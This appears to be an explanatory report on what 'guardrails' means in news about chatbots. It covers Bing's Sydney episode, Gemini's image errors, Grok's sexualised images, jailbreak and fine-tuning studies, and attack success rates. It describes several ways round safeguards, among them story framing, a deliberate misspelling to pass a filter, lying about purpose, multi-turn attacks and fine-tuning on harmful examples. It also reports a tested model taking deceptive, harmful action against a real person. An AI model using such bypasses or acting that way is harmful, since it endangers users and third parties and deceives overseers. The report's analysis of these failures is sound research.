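# "Guardrails" in news reports of chatbot failures

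## What "guardrails" means in news about chatbots

In news reports about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, "guardrails" are whatever a company does to keep a chatbot from producing harmful or embarrassing output. Each chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict which words come next and produces answers by doing so repeatedly. Reporters use "guardrails" for the way a company trains that model, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, separate software that blocks certain answers, limits on conversation length, and the policy documents behind all of these. These measures work and fail in different ways, so "the guardrails failed" can describe several different events.

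### From roads to politics to software

*Guardrail* originally meant a railing. Merriam-Webster dates the word to 1860 and defines it only as a physical railing that guards against danger, especially along a highway. But in June 2026, all four recent press sentences under that entry used the word figuratively. One was about the independence of Indonesia's central bank. Another, from NBC News, was about the AI company Anthropic, which had released its model Fable 5 with guardrails against certain questions about cybersecurity and biology. Wiktionary does list a figurative sense, which covers any barrier against accidents or mistakes.

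An early landmark in American political writing is "No Guardrails", a Wall Street Journal editorial of March 1993. Anderson's *Guardrails* names Daniel Henninger as its writer and says Journal opinion writers kept using the phrase. According to Landrith's *Radley Balko writing for FOXNews.com on No Guardrails?* (2003), the editorial ran unsigned and responded to the murder of David Gunn, an abortion doctor in Florida, which it blamed on the shifting values of society's elite. By guardrails, it meant rules of personal conduct. A passage quoted in The Atlantic's *The Seven Broken Guardrails of Democracy* (2016) complains of people with "no notion of self-control". In that article, David Frum applied the image to Donald Trump's first presidential campaign, listing seven guardrails, including trustworthiness and knowledge of public affairs, that he described as down, snapped or smashed.

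Two years later the political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt (2018) called the fifth chapter of *How Democracies Die* "The Guardrails of Democracy". They explained the phrase again in an article for the American Federation of Teachers. The "soft guardrails" are two unwritten norms: mutual toleration, which means accepting one's rivals as legitimate, and forbearance, which means not using every power the law allows. These guardrails are politicians' own habits of restraint rather than external barriers.

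People were already using the word about AI before ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. *Definition of "guardrail"*, a copy of the Wiktionary entry, quotes Kevin Roose in the New York Times of 21 October 2022, reporting worries about releasing open-source AI models "without guardrails". That December, Roose wrote in a column reprinted by the NZ Herald that ChatGPT's users had "found ways around many of these guardrails". The computer scientist Bryson (2024) recalled in *Guardrails* that guardrails on chatbots were "all the rage" by 2023.

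Technology reporters may have borrowed the word from political reporters, but software companies used it too. Wiktionary's other quotation, from August 2022, is an invitation to "set guardrails" on Visual Studio Live Share, a Microsoft tool for working on code together. Those guardrails were settings that controlled who could join a session.

### Five things a reporter may mean

Safety training is the deepest of the measures. A newly made language model only predicts text, and it will continue a request for something dangerous much as it continues a request for a poem. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations in which the reply to a harmful request is a refusal. They adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, until such refusals become likely. Usually they then have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and shift the weights towards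 the kind of answer the judges preferred. When people do the judging, engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Safety training gives a model a tendency to refuse harmful requests. The tendency is spread through the same weights that hold everything else the model can do, with no separate list of forbidden topics and no switch, so changing it means changing the weights. If the weights stay on the developer's computers, only the developer can change them, along with any customers to whom it offers fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it and alter it. Safety training can fail because an odd wording draws an answer that a plain wording would not, or because later fine-tuning weakens the tendency. It can also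 make the model refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

(A legal commentary, the Federalist Society's *AI Guardrails Will Shape Society. Here's How They Work*, holds that changing what a model gets rewarded for requires a full retraining. That is too strong. Safety training comes after the long and expensive first stage, and a developer can redo it without repeating that stage.)

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator's software places before every conversation, where users normally don't see it. The operator, which may be the company that made the model or another business that rents it, can rewrite the prompt in minutes without retraining the model. The Federalist Society article calls this a "soft" guardrail because the model generally follows the hidden text but nothing compels it to. Bryson likewise says that adding context to nudge a model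 towards acceptable output cannot guarantee success. A chatbot can therefore fail because a user's text outweighs the system prompt, or because the model follows a bad instruction in the prompt.

A filter is a program, separate from the model, that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both. The simplest filters look for words on a list. Others use a classifier, a smaller model that scores text for things like abuse or private information. *What are AI guardrails?* (Krantz and Jonker, 2025), an explainer from IBM, which sells such tools, describes a filter for hate speech and profanity that scans text sentence by sentence and either blocks what it flags or replaces it with a notice. Some filters make the model try again, which can help because the model chooses its words partly at random.

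Whoever runs the service can replace or tune the filter without changing the model. According to Krantz and Jonker, lowering the filter's threshold catches more risks but also flags more innocent text. Every check also takes time. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski argue that filters therefore tend to use fast, lightweight methods, which miss harm that depends on context. For example, medical advice can be plausible but wrong without containing a banned word. All three work for Luminos.AI, an AI risk company, so they have a reason to criticize filters, but the example holds regardless.

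A product limit restricts how people may use the service, regardless of what they ask. Examples include a maximum number of messages, a minimum age, and an image tool that only subscribers can open. The limit is part of the ordinary code of the website or app, and the company can change it quickly, as Microsoft did when it capped conversations with Bing's chatbot in 2023. Such limits are crude, since a harmful exchange shorter than the cap goes through and a determined user can open a second account.

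The last kind of guardrail is the company's written rules. Some restrict what customers may do with the service, and others are instructions to staff about how the model should respond. Managers can rewrite them, and a government or a large customer can press them to. A rule about the model's responses affects its answers only after somebody turns it into training examples, a system prompt, a filter or a limit, and it fails if they do this badly. The company can enforce a rule for customers directly, by closing the account of anyone who breaks it.

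Suppose a supermarket rents a model from an AI developer for a chatbot on its website, and a customer asks, "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" The question is harmless, and a good answer might prevent an accident, but the wording is similar to a request for instructions on making a toxic gas.

Before the customer arrived, the developer had written a rule against helping people make poisons, with an exception for ordinary safety advice, and had trained the model on examples of both. Now the supermarket's software counts the customer's messages. This is the fourth of an allowed twenty, so the question goes to a filter, which scores it as low risk. The software then adds the question to the system prompt, in which the supermarket has asked for short, practical answers about household matters, and sends the whole text to the model. The safety training should make the model more likely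 to warn about bleach and ammonia than to refuse. The filter then checks the answer, which contains the words "toxic gas". A crude word list would block it, but a better filter lets it through, and the customer reads the warning.

### The narrow sense and the broad one

Many engineers count only part of that chain as guardrails. Burt and colleagues define guardrails as filters around an AI system. They say the filters are appealing because a team can add them to a powerful general-purpose model, and update them later, without retraining it. Duke University's *Deterministic AI Guardrails Sounds New. It's Not* (2026) uses a similar definition, contrasting the unpredictable model with rule-based layers that behave the same way every time, such as validation steps and policy checks. A word list fits that description well. A classifier also gives the same text the same score, but nobody wrote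 down its scoring rule, and its mistakes can surprise its makers. The Federalist Society article uses a slightly broader definition, which includes hidden prompts as well as output filters, but it says that training is "not technically" a guardrail.

The broad sense of "guardrails" covers both technical controls and organisational policies. Krantz and Jonker place guardrails in the training data, the model, the application and the infrastructure. They count fine-tuning among them and add corporate governance as a "zeroth" guardrail underneath. Envisioning's *Guardrails*, a glossary entry, includes output filters, system prompts, human-feedback training and organisations' policies. The Scottish Sensory Centre's *BSL AI Glossary*, which explains AI terms for users of British Sign Language, describes guardrails as rules, limits and safety measures. In McGill University's *Guardrails can help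 ensure safe, fair and transparent AI* (2025), the lecturer Simon Blanchette describes them as "systems, norms and checks". Because these sources also use the word broadly, it would be unfair to treat the broad sense as a journalist's mistake.

The word can even refer to restraints on AI companies that aren't built into any chatbot. Dictionary.com's *guardrails* entry illustrates the word with a BBC sentence from December 2026 about pressure on governments to show that guardrails on AI development were keeping pace with the technology.

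The difference matters most when reporters write that someone removed guardrails, as in "researchers removed the guardrails from an open-weight model". In the narrow sense, there may have been nothing to remove, because the developer's filters and system prompt stay on its own service when someone downloads the weights. (A developer may offer a filter as a separate download, but nobody has to run it.) In the broad sense, the sentence means that the researchers weakened the model's safety training.

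Merriam-Webster's *Definition of guardrail* quotes news reports from February 2026 that the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to remove its guardrails, two in particular. The quotations don't make clear whether those two were contract terms, filters or trained behaviour. A company can quickly delete a contract term or switch off a filter, but undoing trained behaviour takes more training.

### Five kinds of failure

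"The guardrails failed" is ambiguous in a second way, even when it is clear which measure the reporter means. The categories below are this report's own, not standard ones. The examples all involve the supermarket chatbot.

| Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone got around a measure | A customer asks for a toxic gas recipe as a scene in a story, and the model writes it |
| Someone removed a measure | The supermarket switches off the filter to make answers faster |
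| Nobody put a measure in | The supermarket launches the chatbot with no filter at all |
| The measure did not cover the situation | The filter's word list is in English, and the customer writes in Polish |
| The measure itself caused the bad result | The filter blocks the warning about bleach and ammonia, and the customer mixes them |

Press reports already describe most of these cases. Roose's December 2022 column was about users who got around measures, and his October sentence was about models released without any. A September 2025 Variety report, quoted in an earlier version of Merriam-Webster's *guardrail* entry, described a legal complaint that accused Midjourney, an image and video generator, of removing guardrails that had blocked infringing videos. The plausible but wrong medical advice that worries Burt and colleagues is a failure of coverage, because the filter works as designed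 but was not designed to catch such advice.

The last row of the table fits the comparison with a roadside barrier worst, because the guardrail itself causes the harm. The Federalist Society article suspects something similar happened in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced pictures of black Founding Fathers, which the article attributes to a hidden instruction.

A single incident can belong in two rows. If the supermarket had switched off its filter and a customer had then talked the model past its safety training, the supermarket would have removed one measure and the customer would have got around another. Some rows are also hard to tell apart from outside. A chatbot whose operator removed its filter last week may give exactly the same answer to the same request as one that never had a filter, so a reader can't tell from a screenshot which it was. The reader would need to know what was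 in place beforehand, from the company's own account, a leaked or published system prompt, or tests run before and after the change.

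## Reports of chatbots that misbehaved in public: Bing, Gemini and Grok

Company statements, leaked instructions and court filings give some idea of which measures were in place when three well-known chatbots misbehaved.

### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft launched a new version of its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, with a chatbot that ran on technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Only a limited group of testers could use it. One of them, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, talked to it for two hours on the evening of 14 February.

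In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) describes a conversation that began with the chatbot's name and rules. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a personality that people repress, and asked the chatbot to answer as its shadow self, as unfiltered as possible. It produced lines about wanting to be free and alive, and later a list of destructive acts. After about an hour it gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, and declared that it loved him. Roose changed the subject, but the replies kept returning to love and to the supposed unhappiness of his marriage. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

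Roose's column uses the terms "hard limits" and "safety filter" rather than "guardrails". The filter deleted some messages just after they appeared on his screen. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) reprints the system prompt, which instructed the chatbot to be positive, to avoid controversy and never to disclose the name Sydney. The last instruction failed when Roose guessed the name in his third message and the chatbot's reply ("How did you know that?") confirmed it. The filter removed the chatbot's first list of destructive acts, but when Roose asked again, stressing that the question was hypothetical, the chatbot gave a similar list that stayed on the screen.

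Bing's chatbot also insulted a reporter for the Associated Press (AP) who asked about its past mistakes, comparing him to Hitler and calling him short and ugly. The AP's story, which NBC DFW ran as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, quotes the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who found it "utterly bizarre that Microsoft decided to remove those guardrails". By "those guardrails" he meant OpenAI's filtering of ChatGPT's toxic output.

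But nobody had shown that Microsoft removed anything. ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot were separate products built on related models, and a measure that exists in one may never have existed in the other. *Why is Bing so reckless?*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, discusses several explanations that Narayanan himself had offered on social media. Microsoft might have released a new model with no safety measures, found the filter too annoying for a search engine, switched it off to learn more from the trial, or relied on the system prompt instead. Marcus added a fifth possibility, that Microsoft had reused safety training from an older model and it didn't work on the new one. The chatbot's insults are compatible with all of these explanations, which cover three of the five kinds of failure: removing a measure, never having one, and having one that didn't cover the new situation.

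Microsoft's post *The new Bing & Edge*, published on 15 February, attributed the problems to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering. The post added that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions. This is plausible, because before every reply the software sends the model the whole conversation so far along with the system prompt. By the second hour of Roose's chat, that input included pages of talk about secret desires, which could counteract the few dozen rules about being positive.

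Length can't be the whole explanation, because the AP got defensive replies after only a handful of questions. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) reports that a user in India posted hostile replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum on 23 November 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Fortune, which ran the story, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft said that its tests in India had used earlier models. The complaint is therefore weak evidence about the model Roose used, but it suggests that Microsoft had a chance to notice the problem.

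Some readers thought the chatbot had followed Roose's lead. *AI #1*, a blog roundup of that week, has a section headed "New York Times Reporter Lies and Manipulates Source, Gets the Story". McGregor makes the case more patiently, comparing the chatbot to an improvising actor who accepts whatever premise a partner offers and builds on it. On this view, Roose supplied a dark character and the model played it. To demonstrate, McGregor told ChatGPT never to use the phrase "two bits", then typed "Shave and a haircut...", and ChatGPT completed the jingle.

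Roose concedes much of this, writing that he had pushed the chatbot "out of its comfort zone". The comparison explains the shadow self very well, but it explains the declarations of love less well because Roose kept trying to change the subject. McGregor thinks the hidden rules, the earlier messages and the habits of internet writing can explain every reply. Perhaps they can, but it is hard to imagine a reply they couldn't explain. Even if this reading is right about why the model wrote what it did, it doesn't excuse the product, because users will steer a public chatbot toward all sorts of subjects.

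On 17 February Microsoft limited testers to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After five turns the user had to start a new conversation, which cleared the text that had been causing the model to misbehave. Microsoft soon allowed six turns, and Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* records a later increase to ten per conversation and 120 per day. The chatbot also began to decline questions about itself.

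Reporters used "guardrails" in different ways when describing these changes. In Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*, the five-turn limit makes it harder to bypass the chatbot's guardrails, so the limit protects the guardrails rather than being one of them. National Public Radio (NPR), in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), described guardrails as something that technology companies were still developing. A year after the conversation, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, a New York Times column that The Nightly reprinted, that Microsoft gave Bing "a lobotomy" and was "installing new guardrails". His wording suggests that Microsoft both altered the model and added something to it. The changes that Microsoft announced in February 2023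 were mostly product limits, which did not alter the model.

The Sydney episode is best described as a situation that the measures did not cover. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected testers to hold hours-long conversations that turned personal. Roose also got around the filter when he rephrased his question, but that was a small part of the conversation. The story became famous for the chatbot's declarations of love, and no one has identified a filter that those got past.

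### Gemini, February 2024

In his 2024 column Roose complained that chatbots had become too boring and refused too many requests. Within days Google had a much bigger problem of that sort. At the start of February it had let its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people, using the image model Imagen 2. Users who asked for Vikings, popes, America's Founding Fathers or German soldiers of the Nazi period got pictures of people of various races, and some who asked for white people were refused. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people.

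The next day Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes for the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't produce players of only one ethnicity, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and was treating harmless requests as sensitive.

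"Tuned" could mean that Google trained the model further or that it changed the text that reached the model. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* supports the second reading, reporting that Gemini was rewriting users' requests to make the images more diverse. OpenAI's image generator had done the same. There is a decent reason to do this, since image models learn from pictures that overrepresent some groups, and a request for just "a woman" tends to produce a stereotype. Rewriting the request is an easy correction, but it fails when the request already implies who should be in the picture, as "a German soldier in 1943" does.

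The press used "guardrails" for all this, sometimes confusingly. In *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, Albergotti (2024) blames errors in the fine-tuning of Google's models, then says in the next sentence that the problem is not the models but "the software guardrails that sit atop the model". Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so at least one of these sentences must be wrong. Albergotti also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had described progress in fixing Gemini's guardrails. Pichai's memo, which the article prints in full, doesn't use the word; it mentions "a substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts". Maginative's *Google CEO Addresses Gemini AI Controversy, Vows Changes* also uses "guardrails" in paraphrasing him. Readers of either article would think Google had said which part it was repairing, but Pichai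 had said only that the results were better.

Platformer proposed loosening the guardrails. That would help with Raghavan's second cause, the needless refusals. It would not help with his first cause unless "guardrails" also covers the rewriting of requests, in which case the fix is to write better exceptions, which takes more work. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, similarly told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work.

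Political critics mostly thought Gemini's images were intentional. Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", according to Eastern Mirror (2024), and *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) lists him among the critics who called the company "woke". House Republicans shared the New York Post's cover story with the caption "Joe Biden's America". The argument reached federal policy in July 2025, when an executive order on AI purchasing (Federal Register, 2025) cited a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures "because it was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). The order doesn't name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* connects the example with Gemini. The order thus described a faulty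 adjustment to one product as a result of how a model was trained. The critics were right that the diversity was deliberate, but nobody has produced evidence that Google wanted black Vikings. Raghavan's account, that a general rule lacked exceptions, explains those images without any such intent.

One of the most widely shared images also involved an ordinary evasion by the user. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* explains that the user deliberately misspelled the request as "German Solidier" to get past a content filter that blocked Nazi images. Another measure, meant to promote diversity, then made the soldiers black, Asian and Indigenous, so the scandal depended on both the misspelling and that measure.

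Google's immediate fix, switching off pictures of people, was a product limit. Pichai promised slower fixes, including new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before the public can. Of the three companies' failures, Gemini's is the clearest example of a measure that itself caused the bad result, because the adjustment changed requests it should have left alone.

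### Grok, 2025 and 2026

Grok is the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX and is called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Grok also answers posts on Musk's social network, X, so its failures tend to be public.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt. If that account is right, Grok was following its instructions. The company began publishing Grok's prompts and promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring.

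In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that supplied the model's input. The update was live for 16 hours and added instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending the politically correct. xAI said this made Grok echo extremist posts, and it removed the code. Microsoft had described similar mirroring in Bing as an unwanted tendency of the model, whereas xAI had instructed Grok to do it. xAI attributed the bad output in both of Grok's 2025 episodes to the system prompt. Gizmodo mentioned "MechaHitler" alongside that month's executive order, which complained about AI-altered depictions of Vikings.

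The largest episode began in December 2025, when X gave all users tools for generating and editing images with Grok. People used them to undress women and children in photographs that others had posted. In a letter of January 2026, 35 attorneys general demanded that xAI do more to stop this. The Illinois Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), cites an analysis that counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over one day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December 2025, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It classified a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted and scaled up the result. It counted swimwear and underwear as sexualised and did not examine users' requests, so the three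 million includes an unknown number of unobjectionable images. Even so, this is the only estimate of scale among the cases here that rests on a random sample.

xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users. A paywall is a product limit of an odd kind, because it changes who may ask for a picture and leaves the tool to accept the same requests. Virginia's attorney general later argued that it "simply made that generation profitable". X also announced in January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes. Virginia disputes that this worked, saying that a separate app and website still allowed it.

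In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, understands it to be the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. xAI alleges that he engineered his requests to defeat Grok's safeguards. Techdirt's critical view of the suit is clear from its title, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). By November xAI had brought at least three suits of this kind.

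On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and SpaceXSI under their consumer protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), an AP report published by AsiaOne, quotes Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, as saying that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature". Much of his evidence is the company's own text. Grok's published system prompt told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" do not necessarily mean that someone is underage. xAI had also advertised Grok as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about safeguards, while Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself unlawful.

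In a reply quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), SpaceXSI says that sexual content involving minors and nonconsensual explicit images of real people have no place in Grok. It says the people who made such material broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also says it tightened its protections promptly and keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics. Both cases were still unresolved on 2 December, and no court had decided whether the states' account was correct.

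The two sides disagree about which kind of failure this was. The company says that users got around its measures. Virginia's account is not fully consistent, because Jones says both that the company "stripped out" industry-standard safeguards, which implies that it once had them, and that it "declined to implement" them, which implies that it never did. The second claim fits the published prompt better. Nothing in the quoted passages shows that Grok's image tools once had stronger protections, and the standard Jones refers to comes from other companies' products. Barmann (2026), in *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*, calls Grok a "no-guardrails AI chatbot". This goes further than Virginia, which alleges that users traded jailbreaks, wordings that got past "what limits Grok did have", and that the company was slow to respond. Grok's measures could have been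 weak and some users could also have worked to get around them, but if the prompt read as Virginia says, many users wouldn't have needed to try very hard.

### From news cases to a controlled test

News reports are good evidence that a failure can happen, and often the best evidence of what a company did next, but they are poor evidence of how common failures are. Mehdi called the Bing incidents "literally a handful" among a million tester previews, and nobody outside Microsoft could check this, because testers shared only their strange conversations. Causes are even harder to establish, because the explanation usually comes from the company, which has a reputation to protect, or from an opponent trying to win a case. Several reports may also rest on the same evidence. Both states' lawsuits draw heavily on earlier journalism about Grok, so an article about the lawsuits does not independently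 confirm that journalism.

A test can remove some of this doubt because the testers know which measures were on. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards deliberately turned off. The model took harmful and deceptive action against a real software project and the person who maintained it. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, says no harm resulted. Anthropic's assessment that month called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

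The testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, so it would be wrong to say that the model broke through those guardrails. Unlike Roose, the institute could run the scenario again with one detail changed. When it told the model that the target was a real and unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful.

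## Reports of jailbreaks and of safety training removed by fine-tuning

Researchers and security companies often try to make chatbots misbehave, and their successes become news. Some use jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past a chatbot's training or instructions, and which leave the model unchanged. Others use fine-tuning, which produces an altered copy of the model and can undo that copy's safety training. Journalists tend to use the same few verbs to describe both.

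### Two reports in the New York Times

Metz (2023) wrote in the New York Times in July that companies spend months adding guardrails to their chatbots and that there was now "a way to easily poke holes in those safety systems". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety had automated the search for jailbreaks. They developed their method on open-source models and were surprised when it also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The companies could block each jailbreak they learned of, but the researchers knew of no way to block them all.

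Besides poking holes, people in Metz's article "break through", "bypass", "circumvent" and "jailbreak through" guardrails. "Bypass" describes a jailbreak better than "break through" because a bypassed barrier is still standing, and the next user who makes the same request in plain words will probably still get a refusal. But a jailbreak is also like a hole, in that other people can use it until the company blocks it.

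Metz returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, written with a colleague, Tiffany Hsu. The article begins with researchers in Italy who used poetic language to trick 31 AI systems. Metz and Hsu now describe guardrails as things that attackers "move beyond", "overrun", breach and "strip away", and write that for many systems they are "more like suggestions than barriers". The Irish Times reprinted the article as *Fooling AI with poetry* and used that last phrase in its picture caption.

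The 2026 article also made a broader claim than the 2023 one. The 2023 article reported a discovery, and one outside expert called the research "a game changer". The 2026 article describes weak guardrails as normal: "Close one loophole, and another would open." Matt Fredrikson, who worked on the 2023 study, appears again in the 2026 article as chief executive of Gray Swan AI, a start-up that helps companies secure their AI systems. He told the reporters that determined people can get past guardrails, "sometimes without significant effort".

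"Suggestions" describes safety training more accurately than "barriers", because the training only makes refusals more likely. But people often ignore suggestions, and the better models are more reliable than that. When Cisco, an American technology company, tried about 2,000 deliberately difficult requests on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one at a time, about 98% failed.

Some of the weakness is also deliberate. The security company LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network for users who lied about their purpose. The loophole was still open weeks after LayerX told Anthropic about it. Closing it might stop some criminals, but it could also stop companies from testing their own defences, which involves much the same work. A stronger barrier would not solve this problem, because the difficulty is deciding whom to let through.

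Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Claude's protections have many layers, "including model training and guardrails built on top of the model", and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". She used "guardrails" in the narrow engineering sense, to mean the checks around the model, while the reporters also used it for the training. Her point is sound for models that run behind filters, since a filter can block an answer that the model would otherwise give, but anyone can run open-weight models without the filters. Companies also watch for suspicious activity and ban accounts. Metz and Hsu report experts' objection that there is a great deal of activity to watch and that companies are wary of barring legitimate users.

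### How a jailbreak becomes a news story

In June 2026 the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British security company, had got ChatGPT to make violent and sexualised images. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the story, explains that Mindgard had slightly altered a widely known prompt, and that the altered prompt didn't ask for anything violent or sexual. According to Malwarebytes, another security company, Mindgard had reported the problem to OpenAI in May, apparently without getting an answer. OpenAI told the BBC that it had added safeguards against this type of request, but Mindgard said that it had then found ways around them.

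In July, Mindgard gave a follow-up to another outlet, Axios. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), labelled an exclusive, reports that the same technique worked on Grok, and Mindgard supplied a video as evidence. Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both could be right, because a model's output is partly random. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, also told Axios he suspected that more testing would produce images serious enough to prompt police involvement. That is a guess by someone whose company's business is finding such failures, and it is weaker evidence than the images.

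The images are reasonably good evidence of a real problem. IBTimes UK reports that the BBC reviewed examples, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have added safeguards if it thought the problem was imaginary. But "jailbreak" is a slightly odd name for it, because a typical jailbreak disguises a request for something forbidden, and this request contained nothing forbidden. The failure is at least partly one of coverage, since a filter that checks requests would have had little to find. Malwarebytes says OpenAI's documentation also mentions a second model that examines the output before the user sees it. That check should have caught the images whatever the request said, but it didn't. So all the layers can fail at once, even if bypassing one doesn't automatically bypass the others.

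Cisco's work reached the public with a number attached. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, drew on a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had extracted information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The headline adds: "Attack success rates hit 88%." (The article also mentions a failure of the opposite kind, in which Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.)

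The 88% appears to come from a different, much more general test. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published two months earlier, reported Cisco's results for 15 closed models, counting two settings of one Grok model separately. In conversations where the attacker could adapt to each reply, between 7.89% and 88.30% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. In May, Cybersecurity Dive correctly described this as a test of resistance to multistage prompts in general. The attacks covered many subjects, and for most subjects each model faced only five attacks. Five attempts can produce a success rate of 80% or 100% but not 88%, so the headline figure is very unlikely to be any model's result on biological weapons. Cisco's researchers may well have obtained dangerous information about biology, but the 88% doesn't measure how often that happens.

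The figure is also atypical. It is the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode switched off, and it fell to 43.47% with reasoning on. The next highest rate was 73.35%, for Gemini 3 Pro, and eight of the 15 were below 17%.

An attack success rate in this test is the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's aim, as judged by Cisco's labelling process. Conley and Chang tell readers not to treat it "as an absolute ground-truth harm rate". The team chose some prompts because they were hard for models to resist, so the rates don't show how often ordinary users get harmful answers. The team also tested the models without the system prompts and filters that surround a finished product. The results therefore mostly measure safety training and leave out the layers that Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to.

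The low rates also need careful reading, because attackers can try again. If each attempt on the most resistant model had an independent 8% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one trick will often resist similar ones, but a low rate per attempt still gives less protection than it seems to.

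The test also makes it hard to think of each model as having a barrier of a certain height, because which model is safer can depend on the kind of attack. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.19% of single requests succeeded, as did 11.16% of attacks spread over a conversation. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, about 34% of single requests succeeded but only 7.89% of attacks spread over a conversation, the lowest rate of any model tested.

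Both companies make money from the problem they describe. Mindgard specialises in finding ways past the protections of AI models. Cisco sells a product called AI Defense, which it presents to business customers in *Securing Your AI Installs Using AI Defense* (2025). IT Brew's *Cisco shows LLMs get worn down by ‘multi-turn’ prompt attacks* (2025) notes that Cisco used an assessment tool of the same name in an earlier test, on open-weight models. This commercial interest affects what gets published, because a security company has little reason to offer a newspaper the story of a failed jailbreak. It doesn't make the findings false, and Conley and Chang are frank about the limits of theirs.

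### The fine-tuning experiments of 2023

*Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence that someone can remove a model's guardrails. It studied two models that were prominent at the time, Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, which was open-weight, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was closed. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading examples, and they could then use the altered version without receiving its weights.

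The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies' own policies prohibited. They tested each model on these requests before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, scored every answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Material used for fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
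|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
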